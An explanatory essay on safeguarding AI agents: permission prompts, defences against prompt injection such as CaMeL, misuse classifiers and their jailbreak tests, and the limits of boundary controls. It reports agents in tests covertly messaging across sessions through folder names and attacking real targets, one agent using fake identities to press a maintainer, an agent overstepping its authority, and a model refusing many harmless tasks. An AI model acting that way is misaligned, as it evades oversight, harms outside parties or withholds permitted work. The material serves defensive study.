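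The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve them from the start, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing an automated reviewer that replaces most of these requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if developers working on their own projects are three times as good as the testers at spotting dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half of them.

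Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Many users had also allowed the agent to run any Python program without asking, which in practice allows almost any command.

The shop can make approval more useful by asking for it less often. If staff had to approve all 2,700 refunds a day, they would probably accept nearly all by habit. If the payment service handles refunds of up to $100 and sends staff only the larger ones, they might see 20 a day and have time to check each one. They should see the price paid, earlier refunds and the customer's photo, because the agent's summary may repeat the mistake they are supposed to catch. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to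 live infrastructure themselves, but its experiment suggests that such reviews work poorly after the reviewer has approved 50 routine commands.

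## Keeping untrusted text from steering actions

An instruction hidden in the courier's web page can lead the shop's agent to cancel an order the customer still wants. The cancellation passes every permission check because none of them tests where the instruction came from.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a similar gap that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. OpenAI advises companies not to let untrusted text alone authorise consequential actions.

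A system can enforce this in code by recording where each piece of data came from and using that record to decide what the agent may do with it. Computer scientists have studied this approach, called information-flow control, since the 1970s. It does not rely on the model to tell instructions from data, which no model does reliably.

### One request through CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind for AI agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which the software developer Simon Willison suggested dividing the work between two models. One has tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

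Suppose a user asks a CaMeL assistant to "send Bob the document he asked for in his last email".

1. The planning model receives only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language:

```
address  = find_contact("Bob")
email    = get_last_email(address)
name     = ask_reader("Which document does the sender want?", email)
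document = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It finds Bob's address in the user's contacts and fetches his last email.
3. The reading model receives the email and returns a document name, say "Q3 budget". The interpreter stores the name without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
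5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that allows or refuses the call. The policy for `send_email` might require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient have permission to read the attachment.

By the last line of the program, the labels could look like this:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `address` | The user's contacts | The user |
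| `name` | Bob's email | The user and Bob |
| `document` | The company's files and, through `name`, Bob's email | Everyone with access to the file |

If Bob has access to the Q3 budget, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise, it refuses or asks the user.

Suppose someone has broken into Bob's account and hidden instructions in his email. An instruction to forward the user's whole inbox would do nothing, because the program has no such step and the reading model cannot add one. Another instruction might get the reading model to return "salaries" as the document name. The interpreter would then fetch the salary file, but the policy would stop the program from emailing it to Bob because he isn't allowed to read it.

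The planning model could also have written a program that takes Bob's address from the email's text. Hidden text could then replace the address with a stranger's. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that his original two-model design had this flaw. In CaMeL, the label on the address shows that it came from an email, so the policy can block its use.

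### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

CaMeL's first guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that only the user's request and other trusted information determine the program, and that the agent makes only the tool calls in the program. The second guarantee is that every tool call satisfies the policies. Both guarantees hold whatever the reading model returns, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

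Neither guarantee ensures that the result is right. If hidden text leads the reading model to return "Q2 budget", and Bob is allowed to read that file too, he gets the wrong document. Hidden text can also distort a summary. The guarantees depend on the user's request being trustworthy, so they don't protect a user who pastes a stranger's text into the request.

Untrusted text can also determine which branch of a program runs, which researchers call branch steering. This matters little when the branches are "send the document" and "tell the user it is missing". But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose which tool ran. In that case, control-flow integrity gave very little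 protection without policies.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. For example, a program could set a variable called `rich` to true, then change it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the second step never runs, so the variable keeps its "public" label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A policy that relies on the label could then leak that information.

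To close such gaps, they designed a small programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that, in any program written in the language, changing a secret cannot affect what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The developer still has to label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

Even a correct interpreter protects only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a coworker. The coordinator put the summary into its instructions to the sending agent, so that agent's planning model treated text from the database as a trusted request. When that text contained a hidden instruction, the sending agent also emailed the details to an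 outsider.

Their fix gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels travel with the data from one agent to the next.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Each pattern achieves some of this by taking an ability away from the agent.

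| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Handle requests nobody foresaw, or react to a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Add a step because of something it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Weigh several documents together |
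| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by a name such as `$VAR` | Base its plan on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Deal with situations the program does not cover |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Use details of the message in its reply |

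The shop could use the action selector for simple requests, such as asking for a link to the customer's last order. It would need something more flexible for requests about torn coats.

How much a pattern limits an agent depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should choose its actions based on untrusted text, so a fixed plan would rarely limit it. An agent that answers questions from a company's databases is more limited. It can still write a query and chart the results, but it can't look at the results and decide to run another query.

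The patterns also leave different risks. With a fixed plan, a hidden instruction in a calendar entry cannot make the assistant email a stranger, but it can change the text of the schedule the assistant sends to the user's boss. With map-reduce, a malicious file can at worst cause the model to misclassify it, for example as an invoice.

### Two simpler rules

Developers can also follow rules that need no special interpreter. David C recommends one from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While the shop's agent reads the courier's page, it should be able to do only what the courier could do, which might include updating a delivery status but not cancelling an order.

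Applied strictly, this rule would stop an email assistant that has read a stranger's message from checking the user's calendar before replying. The shop can avoid this problem by having a separate model read the courier's page and return one of a few fixed values, such as "delivered" or "delayed". The main agent never reads the page, so it keeps its privileges.

The other rule, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is to avoid giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, a stranger can write text that gets the agent to send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

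Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. An agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta shows how an email assistant could comply in three ways:

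- It processes only emails from trusted senders.
- It works in a test environment with no private data.
- It sends emails only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The shop's agent has all three properties, since it reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. Its refund tool already pays only the card used for the purchase. The shop can restrict the third property further by letting the agent send messages only to the customer in the chat. It also has to control which web addresses the agent can visit, because a request can carry data in the address itself.

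Meta cautions that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database although no untrusted text had misled it, and an agent that follows the rule could do the same.

### Versions already in use

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES, an experimental label system in the company's toolkit for building agents. One label records whether data is trusted, and another records how confidential it is. In Microsoft's main example, the model chooses each step as it goes rather than writing a complete program in advance, and the software keeps a combined label for everything the model has read so far.

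In one example, an agent sorts public bug reports, and one report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a comment. If the model follows the instruction, the software lets it read the file but then marks the whole run as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, whether or not the model noticed the trick.

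If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES currently treats it as trusted and public. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse anything not explicitly allowed, and Microsoft is considering a stricter default. The combined label can also be too restrictive, because once the agent reads one untrusted report, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report.

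Other products restrict only outgoing data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI made available in ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. It doesn't stop hidden instructions from affecting ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI recommends it only for people at higher risk because it makes the product less useful.

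Anthropic restricts which web pages its Claude chat product can open. Claude could originally open addresses the user had typed, addresses from Anthropic's search tool and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, a researcher showed that a malicious website could use those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following them. The original rule was also deterministic, but its designers should not have allowed those links.

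### How much the protection costs

A common objection is that such restrictions make agents much less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect using two benchmarks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others. One has 112 industrial tasks, such as finding the sensors relevant to a machine fault. The other has 97 tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, adapted from the security benchmark AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

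| Model | Industrial, without CaMeL | Industrial, with CaMeL | Office and other, without CaMeL | Office and other, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The objection is fair for the weaker models, several of which lost about half or more of their completed tasks on at least one benchmark. The two strongest models lost between 5 and 21 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks on the second benchmark, perhaps because they looked like a security test, so its results there are hard to interpret. On the other 45, its score dropped from 91% to 84%.

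Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before any data arrived, so the agent could not add a step if a tool's result showed that the task needed one. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered GPT-5.5's score by another 3 points on the industrial tasks and 7 on the others.

These figures cover only the fixed program, because the team enabled no data policies. Garby and colleagues measured the effect of policies using AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 of 48 with them. The sample is small, with 16 tasks run three times each, but a second model also completed only 18 runs with policies. Garby and colleagues also cite results for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies and 8 when its developers enabled them.

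The policies brought little measurable benefit in that test. Across both models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded against CaMeL without policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them. The fixed program already stopped most attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the program would never include. A developer might therefore start with fixed programs and write policies only for the few tools that move money or private data. Attackers who knew the design could still target the actions those programs allow, so the benchmark probably understates the value of policies.

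Garby and colleagues' agent, built in their new language, completed 36 of 48 runs with its checks always on. Much of the improvement over CaMeL with policies probably comes from endorsement, where the program explicitly marks a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Without endorsement, the agent completed 30 runs instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another.

Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded. Both were on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labelling the text can't settle this case, because the user has asked the agent to act on the file whatever it contains. Either the system blocks all such payments, or somebody has to check that the file is genuine.

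The drawbacks are greatest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with branches for whatever might happen, such as a cookie banner appearing or a click failing. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. Policies are also hard to write for such agents, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen.

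Some of CaMeL's overhead comes from detecting policy violations halfway through a task. For example, a company might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, but CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect it, perhaps after a long analysis. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it sends the program back to the planning model for repair, although it can also reject some safe programs.

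*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes telling the planning model about the policies and labels, so it can avoid steps that need a person's approval.

These tests measured how many tasks were completed, not running time or the work of writing policies. Microsoft warns that FIDES adds processing to every tool call, and sometimes a second model call, but gives no timings. Debenedetti and colleagues, whom Willison quotes, acknowledge that people have to specify and maintain CaMeL's policies, and that frequent requests for approval can tire users. Willison says he finds such policies hard to think through, even after two decades of working on application security.

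A newer objection is that the best models no longer need this protection. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL lowered its task completion by 13 points in that test, with no measured gain in security. Anthropic commissioned a test of three recent Claude models in its coding tool's auto mode, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. Willison would like more independent confirmation of that result.

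If the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.4%, but they came from only 72 scenarios. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general resistance to attacks, and cite a large public competition in which attackers found ways to manipulate every leading model tested. A fixed program rules out unplanned tool calls even when an attacker finds an attack that the tests missed.

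A fixed program should be only a small limitation for the shop's refunds, which follow much the same steps each time. It would work poorly for an agent that researches new suppliers on the web, because each page may change what to look for next. The shop could let that agent plan as it goes, as long as it cannot access customer data or place orders.

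## Filters that read the model's inputs and outputs

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent how to get a stain out of a white coat, and it recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic gas. The agent makes no tool call, so the payment service and the database receive no request they could refuse. Permissions also can't stop a general-purpose model from giving someone instructions for making a weapon. In both cases the harm lies in the text, which the model has to be able to produce to do anything useful.

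Ordinary code is poor at recognising harmful text. A rule that blocks any reply containing "$240" would catch an improper promise to refund $240, but it would miss "we'll refund the full price" and wrongly block "I'm sorry, we can't refund $240". Developers therefore usually add a classifier, a separately trained model that reads the request, the response or both, and estimates how likely the text is to break a rule.

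### Where the filter sits

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, describe the usual arrangement in four steps.

1. The filter reads the user's message before the main model receives it.
2. If the filter finds a violation, the software blocks the message. Otherwise, the main model writes a response.
3. The filter reads the response along with the message.
4. The software blocks the response or sends it to the user.

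The software can send a suspicious message to a larger classifier or a person for review instead of blocking it. The provider can also investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the filter.

Chat products usually display a response while the model is still generating it, so a filter that waited for the last token would act too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier, trained at Anthropic, that estimates after every token how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the response, but the user keeps the text already displayed.

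### How written rules become a filter

Anthropic's filters start from a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A model that has not been trained to refuse requests writes sample requests and responses for every category on the list. The team then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It adds harmless conversations written by contractors and trains a language model to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to list the permitted categories too, because otherwise the filter blocks too many harmless requests.

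### Setting the threshold

The classifier scores the text, and the developer sets the score at which the software blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, such as questions about chemistry homework. Sharma and colleagues prioritised robustness in their prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

For a later version, the team set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, the filter could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats.

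A filter threshold set on one sample of traffic can give a different refusal rate on another. Anthropic calibrated two filter designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on the company's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

### A boundary control without a guarantee

The guarantee for the shop's refund limit had two premises: the check accepts only permitted requests, and no refund happens unless the check has accepted it. A filter can satisfy the second premise because ordinary software can send every response through it, but that software has to be correct. In tests of Anthropic's prototype, one attack appeared to succeed completely because a coding error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

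The first premise fails because the filter is also a learned model. How it classifies an unfamiliar message depends on how its training generalises, just as the main model's reply does. The developer can measure the filter's error rate on a given set of texts, but cannot prove that it will catch every harmful message.

Filters often do worse on text unlike their training data. For example, Zheng and colleagues say that a filter whose training did not cover copyright may pass "How can I download Netflix shows without paying?" as safe. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two widely used filters on unsafe prompts in English and in Southeast Asian languages. LlamaGuard detected 59% of the prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, while OpenAI's moderation tool detected 60% and 29%. A filter that Shan and colleagues trained for these languages detected 97%, though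 on a benchmark they built themselves.

A filter has practical advantages over a rule trained into the main model. Its task is narrower, so a small model can do it. For example, Anthropic has used a version of Claude Haiku, its smallest line of models, to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4. The developer can also retrain the filter after a new kind of attack without changing how the main model answers unrelated questions.

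A filter is also easier to test, because the developer can run it on millions of stored conversations without running the main model. If people have labelled the conversations, the developer can measure both the share of harmful texts that the filter misses and the share of harmless ones that it blocks.

Zheng and colleagues made updating even easier by training a filter to reason through a written list of rules before giving a verdict. A developer can add a rule about copyright, for example, without retraining the filter. But the new rule is only an instruction in a prompt, so it has the same weaknesses as other prompt instructions.

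### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic tested its prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused 44% of requests, which few customers would accept.

The later version cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. However, the most thorough test with human attackers used the earlier version.

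In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system. The system withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the week the 339 participants had produced one universal jailbreak. The attackers had some help that they would lack in real life, since an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the filter during the week.

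### The 2026 successor

The first design used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's responses, so it could miss harm that was visible only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. This worked better but needed 50% more compute, so the team added a first stage that needs little.

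The first stage is a linear probe, which reuses activations that the main model computes anyway:

```
score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ... + b
```

Each *a* is one activation, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The software averages the score over recent tokens so that one alarming word is not enough to flag a response. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

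The probe screens all traffic. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it escalated about 5.5% to a second classifier. For that traffic, the software based its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The shop could not build such a probe for a model it rents, because it cannot access the model's activations. It would have to rely on its supplier's probe or run a separate classifier.

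The table compares four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
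| Two stages, without a probe | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last design clearly saves a lot of compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain because its score depends on a single failure. Even if it failed as often per attempt as the first design, it would have about a 12% chance of failing no more than once in 198,000 independent attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the last design, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

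Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to the new rate of 0.05%. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

The company puts the extra computing cost at about 1% for Claude Opus 4. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei, the company's chief executive, put it at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Both figures may be right, since they may refer to different filters, and the same filter adds a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model.

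An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. A chemistry teacher may be refused every week, while most users never are.

### Why most flags are false alarms

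Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Over 10 million requests, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

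Fewer than 1 in 100 of the filter's flags are correct. The filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 harmless requests.

These numbers affect what the developer should do with a flag. Reporting each flagged user to the police would mean about 105 false accusations for every correct one. Sending every flag to staff would give them the kind of repetitive work that leads people to approve things out of habit. Blocking the reply does less damage to a harmless user, who can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

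A second stage makes each flag more likely to be correct. If a slower classifier clears 99% of the harmless requests that the first one flagged and keeps 95% of the harmful ones, about 100 harmless and 90 harmful requests remain. Nearly half of the flags are then correct, but the system catches 90 harmful requests instead of 95. Anthropic's two stages achieve a similar reduction, from 5.5% of traffic escalated to 0.05% refused.

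Repeated flags on one account can also be informative, but false alarms don't fall at random. If they did, a user who sent 100 harmless messages would have about a 10% chance of at least one flag and only about a 0.015% chance of three or more. In practice, the chemistry teacher could easily reach three.

### When the model and the filter fail together

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the filter misses it:

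```
P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model fails)
```

Suppose the model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and the filter misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 harmful request in 100,000. But if the filter misses 30% of the requests that the model wrongly answers, both fail on 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times as often.

A filter can have an overall miss rate of 1% whether or not it tends to miss the same requests the model fails on. In a test of 10,000 harmful requests, the model might fail on 10 and the filter might miss 100, with three requests in both groups. The filter's other 97 misses would do no harm, because the model would refuse those requests. A developer who measured the two layers separately and multiplied their failure rates would expect one harmful answer in 100,000 requests, but the actual rate would be 30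 in 100,000.

Such overlap is likely. Developers often train both layers on similar text, so both may be weak in languages that are rare in that text. Attackers also search for messages that get past both layers.

The developer can avoid assuming that the filter and the model fail independently by testing the filter on cases that the model gets wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them, so the filters missed about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded without them. This figure applies only to attacks like those tested.

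Filters that work differently may be less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. This result concerns overlap between filters, and the probe could still share some of the main model's blind spots because it reads that model's activations.

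### Holding back models until the filters improve

In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that filter for misuse. The company said they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

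Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports this pause as separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which the company announced in the same essay.

The statement gives no error rate, but an example shows why a filter that was adequate for one model may not be for the next. Suppose each harmful answer from a new model is ten times as likely to help someone cause serious damage. To keep the expected damage the same, a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests would have to miss only 0.5%. The developer could lower the filter's threshold to catch more harmful requests, which would also block more harmless ones, or delay the release until it has a better filter.

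## What boundary controls cannot do, and how to divide the rules

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether the $240 coat is waterproof. The coat is "shower-resistant" according to the product record, but the agent answers yes, and the customer buys it and gets soaked. The agent did not pay a refund, open another customer's order or follow a hidden instruction, so none of the shop's limits applied.

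Such mistakes can have legal consequences. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline in 2024 to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

### Rules that code cannot express

Code can enforce a rule that depends only on values the software already has, such as an amount, a recipient or the owner of an order. It can't enforce "be honest" in the same way, because honesty depends on what a sentence means, whether it is true and what the reader will conclude from it.

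The shop can turn parts of that rule into code. For example, ordinary software can write the sentence "We have refunded $100" and send it only after the payment service confirms the payment. It can also compare every price in a reply with the product database. But a reply with correct figures can still mislead a customer by leaving out that the coat shrinks in the wash.

Robots have the same problem. Kim and colleagues point out that a filter that prevents collisions cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Limits on speed and force also do not stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove. A model that interprets the scene may recognise both dangers, but it is too slow to prevent a collision.

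A second model at the boundary could make some of these judgements. Lu and Bengio describe a proposed "Predictor", which would estimate the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate how likely the patch was to fix the fault or to interrupt an essential service. Ordinary software would then compare these estimates with fixed thresholds. The developers would not reward the Predictor for the effects of its predictions, so that it has no incentive to mislead people. Like a filter, the Predictor would still give the shop an estimate rather than a guarantee.

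### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

A check that examines one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination. Suppose a thief logs in with a customer's stolen password, asks the agent to change the delivery address, reports a parcel lost and requests a replacement. The agent is allowed to handle each of these requests, and many honest customers make them every day.

The shop can block this sequence by holding replacements for a week after a change of address. But the hold also delays replacements for honest customers who have just moved, and somebody has to think of the trick before they can write the rule. An agent with 20 kinds of permitted action has about 10 trillion possible ten-step sequences (20¹⁰).

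Agents can also use a permission in ways that nobody had in mind. Lu and Bengio describe security tests that OpenAI ran in 2026, in which agents were supposed to work separately but shared a service for installing software packages. From May, agents used the service to leave notes for agents in other test sessions. OpenAI rebuilt the service in July because heavy use had broken it. The rebuild erased the notes, and the agents then began writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

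Some of these agents later exploited software flaws and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None of their permissions covered these actions. But access they needed for their work made the message board possible.

### Simple guards and lost usefulness

Engineers had to choose between trusting a component and guarding it long before language models existed. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two ends of a spectrum. At one end, engineers develop, test and restrict a trained network until they have enough evidence about it. At the other, they accept that they can't get strong evidence, because nobody can analyse the network fully and tests cover only a small part of what it will encounter. They rely instead on a conventional safeguard that they understand almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on the second approach but see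 merit in both.

Their example of a safeguard is automatic emergency braking in a self-driving car. A radar and a few equations can prevent forward collisions under stated conditions, such as on highways at less than 80 miles per hour, and engineers can provide strong evidence that this works. But the system doesn't protect against other dangers, and it may brake hard unnecessarily or cause a rear-end collision.

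Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a layer between the car's main system and its emergency brake. Suppose the main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would treat the box as an obstacle and stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A second trained system could react earlier to the unidentified object and change lanes. Nobody can prove that this second system will work, but it only has to make emergency stops rarer, because the brake can still stop the car if the second system fails.

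The shop could use the same arrangement, with the $100 cap as the brake and a second model that checks doubtful refunds as the middle layer.

A guard also has to suit the place where the system operates. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how people will use it and so can't anticipate the specific hazards. But the shop knows that money leaves through one payment service. The company that builds a system is therefore better placed to write most of its boundary checks than the company that trained the model.

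OpenAI forecast the rates of common misbehaviour fairly well by replaying old conversations, so Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they call language models "completely unpredictable". The shop can reasonably rely on such evidence for frequent, minor mistakes and use a guard for rare, serious ones.

Guards that limit what an agent may read or plan, such as the data-flow designs, also reduce how many tasks it completes.

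### Weights that anyone can run

A developer's boundary controls work only on requests that pass through its software. If the developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's filters, logs or limits. The rules trained into the model remain, but users can weaken them by training it further.

Removing dangerous material before pretraining could make this harder, because the model never learns it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this filtering on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it worked and was selective, but that further training could undo it.

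In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. They rated that risk as low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for fake intimate images. The rating for software vulnerabilities needs rechecking because agents have become much better at attacking software since 2024.

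Open weights do not weaken the shop's limits. If the shop runs an open model on its own servers, the payment service will still reject a $240 refund. But the model's developer can't make someone who downloads the model install a payment service or a filter.

### Boundaries built or configured wrongly

A boundary control can also fail because someone misconfigured it. Anthropic found four such incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test machines to the internet. Lu and Bengio report that in one incident an older Claude model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while in another a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. One case is weak evidence about the newer model, but it shows that the model's own judgement may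 be the only safeguard left when a boundary is missing.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to break into a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents the internet access that a human attacker would have and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, in late July, agents acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs used Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations can use. AISI ran that model 43 times in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

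In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

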